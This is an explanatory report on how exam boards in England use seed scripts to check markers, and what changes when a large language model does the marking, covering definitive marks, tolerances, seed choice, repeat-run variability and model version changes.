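# Seed scripts and the human oversight of exam marking by large language models

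## Seed scripts, automarkers and the examiner who oversees them

A seed script is a student's answer, or a whole exam script, that senior examiners have already marked and that an exam board mixes in with unmarked work to test the marker. The marker does not know which answers are seeds. If the marker's mark on a seed differs too much from the one the senior examiners agreed, the board has reason to check the rest of that marker's work more closely. Most exam boards in England check on-screen marking this way. A board could run the same test on an automarker, which here means a program that uses a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to mark students' answers.

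Morley and Walland (2025), in *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking*, imagine an exam series in which an automarker gives the marks and a human examiner oversees it. Seed scripts go into the marking at random. On one set of exams, the automarker's marks for the seeds deviate from the correct marks. The examiner can see the deviation but cannot find out why the automarker gave those marks.

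The scenario is the first of three that the two researchers, who work for the exam body Cambridge University Press & Assessment, invented to discuss the ethics of automarking. The other two concern a program that marks women down and students who discover phrases that raise their marks. The researchers wrote with the technology of June 2025 in mind, and models have improved a good deal since. But the first scenario depends only on the automarker sometimes giving a wrong mark and nobody being able to trace the reason.

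If a human examiner had marked some seeds wrongly, a supervisor would have asked why. If the examiner had misread one line of the mark scheme, the written rules for awarding marks, the supervisor would know to pull back the answers to which that line applied. Morley and Walland argue that supervisors can trust an examiner's account of a mark more than a model's. In their scenario, the overseer is the examiner responsible for checking the automarker's marks and acting on the results. The overseer has only the marks to go on. When some seeds are marked wrongly, the overseer doesn't know what the fault is or how many other answers it affects, and the program may have marked thousands.

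### The exam and its examiners

An exam is high-stakes when its result has major consequences for the person sitting it. The best-known examples in England are GCSEs, which students take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for the exam regulator Ofqual, treats such qualifications as a kind of social contract in which students submit to a standardised test and, in return, employers and universities value the result. Exam boards write new papers for every session and almost never test the questions beforehand, which makes it harder to train a machine to mark them.

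An item is a question, or part of one, that gets its own mark. For some items the mark scheme gives a single right answer and the marker checks for a match. For others it lists points worth credit and the marker counts how many appear. For longer answers, the scheme often describes levels of performance, and the marker picks the level that fits best and then a mark within it. This requires a good deal of judgement. The education magazine Tes gives the example of a scheme that awards seven to nine marks for "relevant" textual detail and four to six for "appropriate" detail, where markers have to know how the two words differ.

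Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018) put the number of examiners at 63,000, most of them experienced teachers. Ordinary markers answer to team leaders, who answer to a principal examiner, and the others learn to follow the principal examiner's reading of the mark scheme. For marking on paper, Cambridge Assessment's *A simple guide to marking and grading* describes checks in both directions. Team leaders sample each marker's scripts, and principal examiners check the team leaders, who also look at a sample of the principal examiner's own marking. The overseer in the scenario has roughly the role of a team leader, but supervises a program instead of a team of markers.

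When marking is done on screen, boards usually split scripts into items and send them to different people, so many examiners may contribute to one student's total. Each answer still tends to be marked only once because, according to Williamson, marking has to fit into a narrow window and boards do not consider it efficient or feasible to mark everything twice. A second examiner is unlikely to see an answer unless a quality check selects it or somebody queries the result. Some subjects with long answers use blind second marking, in which another examiner marks the answer without seeing the first mark, but only on part of the work. Seeding costs less because the board pays for the senior examiners' opinion once, in advance, and can then compare any number of markers' work with it.

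### What counts as a wrong mark

A seed's definitive mark is the mark that senior examiners agree for it. The tolerance is the largest difference from that mark that still counts as acceptable marking. In Ofqual's example, an item worth 8 marks has a definitive mark of 6 and a tolerance of plus or minus 1, so an examiner who gives 5, 6 or 7 has marked acceptably. An item worth a single mark would probably have no tolerance, because the answer either earns the mark or does not. On bigger items, the tolerance allows for legitimate differences between competent examiners.

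A deviation is any difference from the definitive mark, so a 5 in this example is a deviation, but within tolerance. A 4 is out of tolerance. It helps to record the direction of a deviation as well as its size. If *m* is the marker's mark and *d* is the definitive mark, the signed error is *m* − *d*, and the mark is out of tolerance when the error's size, ignoring its sign, exceeds the tolerance. A 4 gives a signed error of −2 (severe) and an 8 gives +2 (lenient). Both are out of tolerance, but a marker whose errors all go in the same direction has a different problem from one whose errors scatter. Williamson cites the assessment researcher Paul Newton, who argues that people forgive random error in exams more readily than bias because random error shows no partiality.

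The status of a definitive mark depends on the item. Where there is one right answer, the definitive mark is simply correct. For an essay there may be a range of legitimate marks, and the definitive one is the mark of the most senior or experienced examiner. Williamson prefers to speak of a marker's "agreement" in such cases and keeps "accuracy" for items with one right answer. Morley and Walland rightly put "correct marks" in quotation marks when they set out their scenario. If an automarker misses the definitive mark on an essay, its mark differs from the senior examiners' but may still be legitimate. Exam boards treat the difference as error for the purpose of the test, because they could not run the test otherwise.

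When a human examiner fails a seed, the system temporarily stops them from marking that item, and a team leader reviews their marking and gives feedback. An examiner who keeps failing may be permanently barred from marking the item. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) adds that the board may also correct the examiner's earlier marks. An overseer can stop an automarker too, but the feedback step has no obvious equivalent because it assumes a marker who can say what went wrong and take advice about it.

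### How a program arrives at a mark

Automated marking is much older than language models, and the older programs behave differently enough that grouping them with language models causes confusion. Williamson sorts the systems into five routes from answer to mark, labelled A to E. Route A applies a simple rule, such as one mark for anyone who wrote "oxygen" and none for anyone who did not, along with a decision about which misspellings to accept.

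Route B is the classic scoring engine. Its designers choose measurable features of a text by hand, such as the complexity of the vocabulary, and may use more than a thousand of them. A statistical procedure then finds the weighting of these features that best reproduces the marks people have already given to a set of answers. A trained person can follow how the features combine. The designers can also leave out features such as the length of an answer, which may predict human marks well but is not part of the construct (the knowledge or skill that the exam measures).

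In Route C, developers train a deep neural network from scratch on marked answers, instead of choosing features by hand. Training determines which properties of the text affect the mark.

Routes D and E both start from a large language model, a very large network that developers have trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. In route D, developers train it further on marked answers, a step known as fine-tuning, until it sorts new answers into the marks on the scale. In route E, the operator skips this step and gives the model a prompt containing the mark scheme, the student's answer and perhaps a few marked examples. The model then generates a mark as part of its output text. Williamson points out that the mark scheme remains an input and does not become part of the model. The operator has to test how closely the marks follow it.

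| Route | What produces the mark | Where examiners' judgement enters | Can an expert follow how the mark came about? | Same answer, same mark every time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Statistical model with hand-chosen features | Marked answers and the choice of features | Yes | Yes |
| C | Neural network trained from scratch | Marked answers | No | Yes |
| D | Language model, fine-tuned | Marked answers | No | Not necessarily |
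| E | Language model, prompted | Mark scheme and prompt | No | Not necessarily |

The automarkers in the following sections belong to routes D and E. A learning algorithm set their internal parameters, often billions of them, by adjusting them repeatedly until the predictions improved, so nobody wrote the rules they use to mark. A concept such as photosynthesis is not stored at any one point in the network, so even the designers cannot simply read off why a particular answer got a 4.

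The last column of the table may surprise people used to ordinary software. Williamson cites research in which language models gave different outputs for identical inputs, even on the settings that should make them most repeatable, so an overseer who sees one bad mark on a seed cannot assume that a second run would repeat it.

Route E has commercial appeal for exams like GCSEs. The questions are new each session, so there are no marked answers to train on when marking begins, and a board that wanted route D would first have to pay people to mark a good number of answers. In the research on essay scoring that Williamson reviews, systems trained for one particular question still tended to outperform general-purpose ones, though those studies date from 2024 and 2025 and the gap may have narrowed. Handwriting is an obstacle for every route, because most candidates in England still write by hand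 and a program has to turn their scanned answers into text before marking can begin. A deviation on a seed could therefore come from an error in that conversion rather than from the language model.

### Where programs already give marks

In England an AI system may not be the sole marker of a regulated qualification. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking*, published in January 2026, restates this rule and gives two kinds of reason for it. First, marking must involve human judgement. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, from Gateway Qualifications, explains to the schools and colleges that use its qualifications that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person" who marks or reviews marking. Second, AI marking may be biased or inaccurate, and it is difficult to give reasons to a student who challenges a mark. Better models could weaken the second objection but not the first, because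 a more accurate program would still not be a person.

Morley and Walland's arrangement would break the rule as Williamson reads it, because she extends it to AI as the *primary* marker. International guidelines on test technology do recognise the arrangement, as fully automated marking with some human review. Williamson does not settle how much human involvement, or what type, would be enough for accountability.

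Ofqual's position has held through 2026. Its chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January that AI was not yet ready to mark alone but could pick up unexpected patterns in examiners' marks, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reports that in a speech that summer, Bauckham called AI "not actually as good as you might think" at marking and insisted that people must stay in charge. The regulator does support AI in quality assurance, where the program checks the examiner instead of the other way round. For example, a program might mark the same answer as an examiner, and a large gap between the two marks would send the answer to a second examiner.

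Automated marks already count elsewhere. Williamson describes automated essay scoring as well established in the GRE, a test for graduate school admission, and in TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Both adopted it before large language models were available.

Texas is the best-documented recent case. Since December 2023, the state has used an automated engine to score written answers in its STAAR school tests, with people reviewing a quarter of the scores. According to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), the education agency collected thousands of answers that people had scored and programmed the engine to assign the same scores. Officials stress that the engine is not generative AI, because it does not "learn" from one answer to the next. But a language model with fixed parameters does not learn that way either,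 so this is a poor test of whether the engine is generative AI. If the officials are right that it is not, the engine is not a route E system, but it could still be any of the others that learn from marked answers.

Schools have grown suspicious of the scores. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 64,489 requests to rescore written answers on the reading tests in spring 2026, against 21,620 a year earlier and 2,758 in 2024. After human review, the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores. Computers had originally given 58% of those scores and people 42%. These percentages don't show whether computers or people mark more accurately, because the answers that first go to people may be harder, and districts choose what to send back. Districts also pay $50 for each test whose score does not change, as KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR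 tests triple statewide* (2026) notes, so they have good reason to send only the answers they think scored too low. Rescoring requests therefore rarely reveal generous marks. Seed scripts can reveal them, because the definitive mark does not depend on who would gain from a change.

Texas has also begun to rescore some answers without waiting for a request. One district, Somerset, told KSAT that the state now selects students whose reading scores fall within one point of the next performance level. In another district, Northside, the new process affected 23% of the reading tests in grades 3 to 8. The process sensibly directs human attention to the scores where a small error would do the most damage, but it leaves the engine's other marks unchanged.

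New Jersey widened its use of AI scoring for essays and short answers in new state tests in spring 2026, and human scorers mark the answers that the system flags. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal reported in *AI評分學生作文 新州全州測驗引批評* that the supplier, Cambium Assessment, also built the system that produced about 1,400 wrong scores in Massachusetts the year before. In New Zealand, the qualifications authority uses AI to mark reading, writing and maths tests that count towards the national school qualification. A teachers' union paper quoted the authority's figure of over 80% agreement with human markers. Citing the same paper, *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'* in the Otago Daily Times reported that the number of human check markers fell from 100 in 2024 to 34 in 2026. An agreement rate alone does not show how far off the remaining marks were, or in which direction. Neither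 newspaper identifies the type of model, so these cases do not show that a large language model is marking a live high-stakes exam.

British experiments since January have been lower-risk. A school in Yorkshire tried AI marking on mock exams, at about 45p for each long answer. Edexec's *Yorkshire School Trials AI to Mark Exams Amid Workload and Cost Concerns* noted that teachers' workload rose temporarily because they marked the same papers alongside it. Jisc, which provides digital services to British colleges and universities, ran pilots of AI marking and feedback with 38 of them. FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach* reported that the tools did better where staff had written clear criteria from the start. Participants also found it hard in practice to keep a human in the loop. Parallel marking, in which staff mark the work themselves as well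 as running it through the tool, helped with this.

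## How the correct mark on a seed script is decided

Exam boards cannot prepare seeds before the exam, because nobody knows how students will answer new questions. Between the exam and the start of live marking, senior examiners read real answers, choose some of them as seeds, agree a definitive mark for each and set a tolerance for the item.

According to Tes' *How are GCSE and A-level exams marked?* (2024), the principal examiner and a team leader mark hundreds of papers and decide, for each question, what an answer needs to satisfy the mark scheme. They finish the scheme at about the same time. Morin, Holmes and Black (2018), in *Online standardisation*, describe a meeting at which senior examiners choose scripts for training the other markers and adjust the draft scheme to fit the answers students gave. Team leaders attend if the exam paper has few candidates, but only the most senior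 examiners attend for larger papers.

A late change to the mark scheme can make the marks already set on some seeds wrong. If the senior examiners first refuse the chemical symbol for oxygen and later accept it, they have to go back to every seed on which they refused it.

Accounts differ on who sets the definitive mark. Ofqual describes a group of senior examiners who all agree on it. The Welsh exam board WJEC says in its published procedure, *Marking of examination scripts*, that "a senior examiner" marks the seeds beforehand. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016), in *Marking consistency metrics*, examined seeding at four boards for Ofqual and found that one or more senior examiners usually set the mark, often including the principal examiner. The boards kept no formal record of who had taken part, so an overseer may be unable to find out how much thought went into a particular definitive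 mark.

A seed is a real candidate's answer, and the definitive mark also counts towards that candidate's result, whatever marks other examiners later give the answer when they are tested on it. If the senior examiners set the wrong mark, they misjudge the candidate as well as the examiners being tested.

### Which answers become seeds

WJEC has examiners mark eight seeds for each item before live marking begins, and more seeds later. Eight seeds are plenty for a one-mark item, but they cannot cover every possible mark on an eight-mark item, which has nine including zero.

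Rhead and colleagues recommend choosing seeds from the whole range of marks, including zero and full marks. In their example, the seeds for a ten-mark item all have definitive marks between 3 and 7. An automarker that never awarded a 10 could pass every seed.

The difficulty of the seeds also matters. Examiners will agree perfectly on a set of blank answers, so the board will learn nothing about their judgement. Seeds that many examiners fail may be the most useful, because they expose a part of the mark scheme that people misread. Removing them would improve the board's figures but make the test worse. If too many seeds are awkward to mark, however, markers will look less consistent than they are on ordinary work. The share of seeds that an automarker fails is therefore an estimate of its error rate in live marking only if the seeds resemble the rest of the answers.

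Senior examiners choosing seeds for human markers have some reason to avoid terrible handwriting, because they want to test how a marker applies the scheme, not how well the marker reads. But neat seeds would barely test how well an automarker reads handwriting. A board would do better to include some messy answers and label them, so that the overseer can compare the automarker's results on neat and messy answers.

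Some questions may have no seeds. One exam paper had more than 20 questions, many of them optional, but an update of *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2018) had seed data for only 11 of the questions.

The senior examiners set the tolerance along with the marks. Tes gives the example of a 20-mark question on which 13, 14, 15 and 16 are all acceptable and 12 is not. The 2016 data are good evidence for a wider tolerance on items worth more marks, because the spread of examiners' marks around the definitive mark grew roughly in proportion to the item's maximum. But a tolerance applies to every answer to an item, while legitimate disagreement varies from answer to answer. On one answer with a definitive mark of 6, a 5 may be defensible and a 7 may not, but a tolerance of one mark accepts both. The boards' systems store a single definitive mark for each seed and no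 record of which other marks the senior examiners would have defended, so nobody can tell afterwards whether a mark within tolerance was defensible. Tes reported the same limit in Ofqual's analysis, which does not distinguish unacceptable error from justifiable inconsistency.

### Correct marks and senior examiners' marks

Williamson's distinction between accuracy and agreement comes from Bramley's *Quantifying marker agreement* (2007), which is about human markers. Bramley uses "accuracy" mainly for items worth one to three marks with an objective mark scheme, and "agreement" for essays worth ten marks or more, because no procedure exists for determining an absolutely correct mark for an essay.

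When the answer to an item is a single word, such as "oxygen", the definitive mark on each seed follows from the rule the senior examiners have settled, so an automarker that gives a different mark is indisputably wrong.

Points-based schemes, where the marker counts creditworthy points, usually come close to this. Bramley and Dhawan (2010), in *Estimates of reliability of qualifications*, a study for Ofqual, think the correct mark for a short answer is usually unambiguous. Whether it is depends on the answer as much as on the item. Williamson cites research in which examiners could mark a strong answer by matching it to the scheme, but had to weigh up the meaning of a long or unexpected one. The definitive mark can therefore be a matter of fact for one seed and a judgement for another seed on the same item.

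Under a levels-based mark scheme, which describes levels of performance, the marker may judge several criteria separately and add up the marks. An English writing task, for example, might offer 24 marks for content and organisation and 16 for technical accuracy, so a total of 19 could be 12 plus 7 or 9 plus 10. An automarker could therefore match a definitive total of 19 with both parts wrong, and the overseer would see no error. The board can prevent this by recording a definitive mark for each criterion.

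The reasons for a definitive mark can also be recorded. Morin and colleagues surveyed 12,681 examiners about their training and stressed that markers need to know whether they reached a matching mark for the intended reasons. Fewer than half of the examiners said they could see a clear written rationale for the definitive marks they trained on. Those who had rationales tended to read them only when their own mark was different. Written reasons are more useful when the marker is opaque, because an overseer who cannot find out why the automarker gave a script 4 can at least find out why the senior examiners gave it 6.

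If the principal examiner's mark is treated as definitive, the principal examiner can never be counted as severe or lenient. If that person marks essays one mark too harshly, a perfectly fair automarker will have an average signed error of +1. The alternative is to take the mean, median or most frequent mark of several examiners. *A review of literature on marking reliability research* (Tisi, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2013) calls this a fundamentally different approach, because combining marks means accepting that examiners can legitimately differ, whereas the present system treats the most senior examiner's mark as the truest. Both approaches are workable, but the overseer has to know which one the board used, because it determines whether a deviation is a departure from the principal examiner's standard or from a consensus.

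### How far qualified examiners differ

Researchers have measured how closely examiners agree for decades by having them mark the same scripts. Bramley and Dhawan review several such studies. Newton's 1996 study of GCSEs found correlations between first and second marks of at least 0.992 in maths and between 0.81 and 0.95 in English, where 1 means that the two sets of marks rise and fall exactly together. The English figures are probably inflated, because the second examiners could see the first examiner's comments. In 2006, Massey and Raikes found correlations of 0.992 for a chemistry A level and 0.745 for economics.

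Correlations do not show whether a marker is consistently severe or lenient. If a marker always gives one mark too many, their marks still correlate perfectly with the correct marks, so the differences between marks are more useful. In Vidal Rodeiro's 2007 study, blind second marks on a 40-mark GCSE English paper differed from the first marks by an average of 4.49 marks, more than a tenth of the marks available.

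Seeds have since produced far more data, because every seed an examiner marks gives a comparison with a definitive mark. Rhead and colleagues collected about 11.8 million of these comparisons for their 2016 report. Agreement was high in physics, where examiners marked seeds nearly 2.2 million times in 2015. They matched the definitive mark about 95% of the time and were within one mark 99% of the time. Their errors were split almost evenly between severe and lenient. Most of the physics items were worth six marks or fewer and had objectively right answers. Across the subjects in the report, exact agreement fell steeply as the maximum mark rose.

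The 2018 update used about 16.2 million seed markings from summer 2017 to estimate how often marking differences would change a grade. For each item, Rhead and colleagues calculated the mean and variance of the signed errors. They added these up across the items in a qualification, assuming that errors on different items are independent, and worked out how often the total error would move a candidate across a grade boundary. The chance of getting the "definitive" grade, the grade the definitive marks would produce, ranged from 0.96 in a maths qualification to 0.52 in an English language and literature qualification. The chance of getting a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95 in every qualification.

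Some of the examiners' marks were legitimate alternatives to the definitive ones, so the 0.52 does not mean that they got 48% of the grades wrong. Narrow grades also lower the figure, even if the marking stays the same. The calculation treats every definitive mark as right, which Rhead and colleagues acknowledge will not always be true. They add that some senior examiners may later be given seeds they helped to set and remember the marks, which would make the marking look more consistent than it is.

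### The 2026 GCSE benchmark

*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) compares language models with examiners on the same scale, using 32,534 answers that students wrote to 328 questions in mock GCSE exams. Two qualified examiners marked each answer independently. The researchers gave each model the question, the mark scheme and the answer, and asked for a mark. They used one generic prompt and each model's lowest reasoning setting, so this is the most basic form of route E.

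They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It compares the disagreement between two markers with the disagreement that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two markers' marks) ÷ (average squared difference if the same marks were paired at random)

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 1 when two sets of marks are identical and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. It squares the differences between marks, so one disagreement of two marks counts as much as four disagreements of one mark. Fox and colleagues calculated QWK for each question and averaged the results, giving more weight to questions worth more marks.

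| Subject | Answers | Examiners with each other | Best model with the examiners | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English language | 899 | 0.65 | 0.75 (GPT-5.5) | +0.10 (0.04 to 0.14) |
| Maths | 6,013 | 0.84 | 0.86 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | +0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) |
| Sciences | 25,622 | 0.69 | 0.74 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | +0.06 (0.04 to 0.07) |

The best models agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other, as a marker with less random error would. Suppose each examiner gives the right mark plus some random error, and the two examiners' errors are unrelated. Both errors affect how well the examiners agree with each other, but only one affects how well an examiner agrees with a perfect marker, who always gives the right mark. On these assumptions, if the examiners' QWK with each other is *r*, the perfect marker's QWK with either of them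 is 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*). For English that is about 0.79, so the best model's 0.75 was close to the score expected of a perfect marker.

A model may also agree with both examiners because it shares a weakness of theirs, such as a tendency to over-reward fluent prose. Comparing the two examiners' marks cannot reveal an error they share, and Fox and colleagues accept that two people do not represent examiners in general. The benchmark has no principal examiner and no definitive marks, so its results do not show how often these models would have passed a board's seeds.

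Fox, Samra and Jung work for Medly AI, a company that sells AI marking, and the answers came from Medly's own mock exams, which imitate official papers. The English results come from only eight questions, all with typed answers. About 15% of all the answers included handwriting, which students entered on a screen, so no paper scripts needed scanning. The paper mentions no standardisation meeting for the examiners. Examiners who had trained on the same definitive marks might have reached agreement above 0.65, and the models' lead might then have been smaller. Bramley objected more fundamentally to kappa in exam marking because it measures how far markers improve on chance, while a board wants to know how far they fall short of perfection.

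Even with these reservations, the English result is awkward for seeding. If a board had taken either examiner's marks as definitive, the best model would have deviated from them on many essays, and so would a marker who was always right.

### When the definitive mark is wrong

An out-of-tolerance mark on a seed may therefore mean that the seed's definitive mark is wrong. With human markers, a board can easily notice this because many examiners mark the same seed. Rhead and colleagues warn that if the mark examiners give most often differs from the definitive mark, the definitive mark may be wrong. They also describe an exam paper with two optional questions where examiners were on average 2.5 marks more severe than the definitive marks on one question and 1.2 marks more lenient on the other. The averages don't show whether the examiners shared a misreading or the definitive marks were wrong.

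Bramley and Dhawan (2011), in *Investigating and reporting information about marker reliability in high-stakes external school examinations*, found a related pattern in 21 exam papers from June 2009. Differences between seed scripts explained more of the variation in marks than differences in severity between markers did. Examiners as a group marked some seeds severely and others leniently. Wrong definitive marks would produce this pattern, but so would answers that most examiners find hard to judge. Random error was much larger than either the seed effect or the marker effect. The sample under-represented papers with long essays.

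In Morley and Walland's scenario the automarker gives all the marks, so there is no longer a large group of examiners whose marks could provide the warning. Running the program twenty times on the same seed script does not replace them, because any systematic error in the model would affect all twenty runs.

The board then has to test definitive marks before relying on them. The obvious method is to have several senior examiners mark each proposed seed independently and write down their marks and reasons before discussing them. In Vidal Rodeiro's English study, the average difference between the first and second examiners' marks fell from 4.49 to 1.84 when the second examiners could see the first examiner's marks and comments. So if four seniors agree with the principal examiner after hearing the principal examiner's mark, the board may have little more than one opinion. If each senior's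 random error has a standard deviation of 2 marks, the random error in the average of four independent marks has a standard deviation of 1, although averaging doesn't reduce an error they all make. Boards struggle to find enough examiners to mark everything once, but getting a few extra opinions on eight seeds per item adds little work.

If the independent marks cluster around the proposed definitive mark, the board can use the seed with some confidence. If they cluster elsewhere, the seniors need to look again at the answer and perhaps at the mark scheme. If they scatter widely, the answer may have no single right mark. The board could still use it as a seed by recording a range of acceptable marks, and dropping every such answer would leave only easy cases in the test. Other language models could help pick out seeds worth a second look, since marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120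 at the list prices Fox and colleagues used. But they should not settle the mark, because the seeds are meant to test such models.

Some wrong definitive marks will get through and be discovered only when the automarker deviates from them. The overseer can then send the seed to senior examiners who know neither the definitive mark nor the automarker's. If their marks support the automarker, the board should withdraw the seed. WJEC's published procedure has no step for this, but fairly clearly the board would stop using the seed, recalculate the automarker's results without it and reconsider any action it had taken because of the failure. It would also correct the mark of the candidate who wrote the answer, and check other seeds on which the examiners who set the wrong mark might have made the same mistake.

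Rechecking only the failed seeds would bias the results in the automarker's favour. The board would find the wrong definitive marks that counted against the automarker but miss those that it happened to match, so each round of corrections could only improve the automarker's record. To avoid this, the overseer should also send the senior examiners some seeds that the automarker passed, mixed in with the failures, without saying which are which.

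## How seeds are placed in live marking, and what changes when the marker is a program

Human examiners have to qualify before they start live marking. In the practice stage that Morin and colleagues describe, they can look up the definitive mark for each answer and the reasons for it. In the qualifying stage they mark without that help, and the result decides whether they may start. According to Pearson's *ePEN2 Supervisor User Guide* (2024), the manual for one English board's marking software, an examiner who fails the first qualifying set on an item can try a second if the board's subject team agrees. The software permanently locks out anyone who fails both.

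Examiners are still tested after they pass. According to Ofqual, some systems require them to mark a few seeds within tolerance every time they log on. More seeds then appear unannounced among the live answers. Rhead and colleagues say seeds typically make up about 5% of answers. Some boards insert single items and others whole scripts.

Boards differ in how many failures they allow. Ofqual describes a system in which one mark out of tolerance stops the examiner from marking that item, although they can carry on with others. WJEC stops an examiner who fails to mark enough seeds accurately. After the team leader's review, the examiner has to mark further items before going back to live marking. Janison's *Enrolment based marking*, a help page for its marking software, gives an example in which the system suspends a marker after the second failure. If AQA permanently stops an examiner, someone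 else may re-mark their work, according to the exam board's page *Quality assessment*.

The seed's own candidate keeps the definitive mark throughout, and the same should hold however often an automarker marks the answer.

### One marker in place of hundreds

In summer 2025, Ofqual counted about 73,000 examiner contracts for more than 17 million exam scripts. Seeding developed for a workforce like this, in which examiners mostly make mistakes independently of each other.

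Suppose 100,000 candidates answer an item and 200 examiners share the marking. Each marks 500 live answers and, at the 5% rate, about 26 seeds. An examiner who misreads the mark scheme can spoil at most 500 marks, and when the system stops that examiner, 199 others can take over the work. If a single automarker marks the item instead, the same misreading affects every answer it applies to. Stopping the automarker also stops all marking of the item, so the board can realistically do so only if it has examiners in reserve.

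Seeds also yield different information when the marker is a program. If the board has 50 seeds for the item, the 200 examiners together mark each one about 100 times. The automarker would also mark each seed about 100 times, but those marks would all come from one marker. They would show very precisely how it treats those 50 answers, but not how it treats any kind of answer missing from the 50. A board with an automarker would do better to use its senior examiners' time on more seeds and insert each one less often.

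Rules that count failures also stop working at this scale. An automarker that marks 99% of seeds within tolerance would still fail about 50 times in 5,000 attempts, and the rule in Janison's example would have suspended it after the second failure. The rule has to be based instead on the rate of failure, or on whether failures cluster on one seed or one day.

The board can correct an automarker by changing its prompt, whereas a team leader would talk to a human examiner. The model then processes the new wording with every answer, including those it used to mark correctly, so the board has to treat the corrected automarker as a new examiner who has not yet qualified.

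The program is easier to test than an examiner in two respects. First, it doesn't tire. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) compared people and models that graded the same work twice, and found higher correlations between repeat runs of one model, on unchanged settings, than between one person's two sessions. Second, a model that handles each answer in a separate request keeps no memory of the last one, so the board can reuse a seed that an examiner might recognise.

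### The same seed, marked again

A language model writes its mark as text, one token (a word, a piece of a word or a digit) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The same answer often gets different marks on different runs even at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most probable token, which should make the mark the same every time.

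In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had one model repeatedly mark short physics answers and physics essays at temperature 0. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) ran an automarker on a university machine-learning course and repeated the marking of one homework five times. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) covers three models fine-tuned to mark handwritten exams, with randomness deliberately left in.

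| Model | What it marked | Temperature | Runs | Identical mark in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,151 short physics answers, with a model solution | 0 | 5 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60 scripts of physics essays | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 students' homework (total score) | Low | 5 | 65% |
| GPT-5 | The same homework | 1 | 5 | 13% |
| Three fine-tuned vision models | 291 marking criteria in handwritten exams | Above 0 | 5 | 36% to 50% |

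Marks for the short answers varied little between runs. When Yeadon and colleagues withheld the model solution, 123 answers got different marks on different runs, but 100 differed by only a single mark. Marks for the essay scripts varied much more. Their totals, out of 100, had a standard deviation of about 3 marks between runs, and some changed by as much as 15. Only about 10% of the marks on individual essays stayed the same, so adding up several essays does not explain the variation. These essays were a hard case, since the human markers hardly agreed on which were better.

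Among the 23 students, the largest difference between any one student's five totals was 1 point with GPT-4.1 and 5 points with GPT-5. Hajizada and colleagues attribute this gap to temperature, which could not be set below 1 for GPT-5. But the two models also differ in other ways, and the sample is small.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and some systems are already much steadier. *Explain Your Code* (2026) repeatedly re-graded the transcripts of students' oral exams. The scores for a transcript had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the standard deviation between students was at least 8.8. A board therefore has to measure how much its own automarker's scores vary on its own items.

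Even at temperature 0, a model can give the same script different marks because of how servers run it. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The model's probabilities come from very long sums, and computers round each intermediate result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a change in batch size can change how the server carries out these sums. This usually makes no difference to the output. But if "5" and "6" are almost equally probable as the next token, a tiny change can reverse which is more probable, and the candidate gets a different mark. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also reports that a prompt can produce one output when run alone and another in a batch.

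Engineers can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows the server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output slowed the whole batch, cutting the server's output from 931 tokens a second to about 415. Commercial services therefore rarely offer repeatable output. A board that ran a model on its own machines could decide to accept the delay.

When an automarker's marks vary between runs, passing a seed once is weak evidence that it marks that answer reliably. Suppose its mark for a particular answer falls within tolerance 90% of the time, and each run is independent. A single run will usually pass, even though one in ten candidates who wrote such an answer would get an unacceptable mark. The chance that five runs all pass is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. But the 90% could instead be the share of seeds that pass. If an automarker always passes the same 45 of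 50 seeds and always fails the other five, its results don't vary between runs, and repeating the test gives no new information. The overseer can distinguish the two cases only by having the automarker mark some seeds several times.

The board might respond by marking every live answer three times and taking the middle mark. If each run has a 90% chance of being within tolerance, the middle mark is within tolerance at least 97% of the time. Seeds and live answers must then go through the same number of runs, because testing the middle of three marks reveals little about the accuracy of a single mark. Repeated marking also doesn't correct an automarker that is consistently harsh. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark essays at least three times each and found that averaging the runs made the scores steadier without making them accurate.

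### When the version, prompt or settings change

Sunkavalli's study also has the clearest measurements of how marks change when a model's maker replaces it. The 12 models marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Five pairs of these models consisted of a model and its successor, and in all five the average mark shifted by more than chance would explain.

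| Older model | Newer model | Change in average mark (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | −71 |

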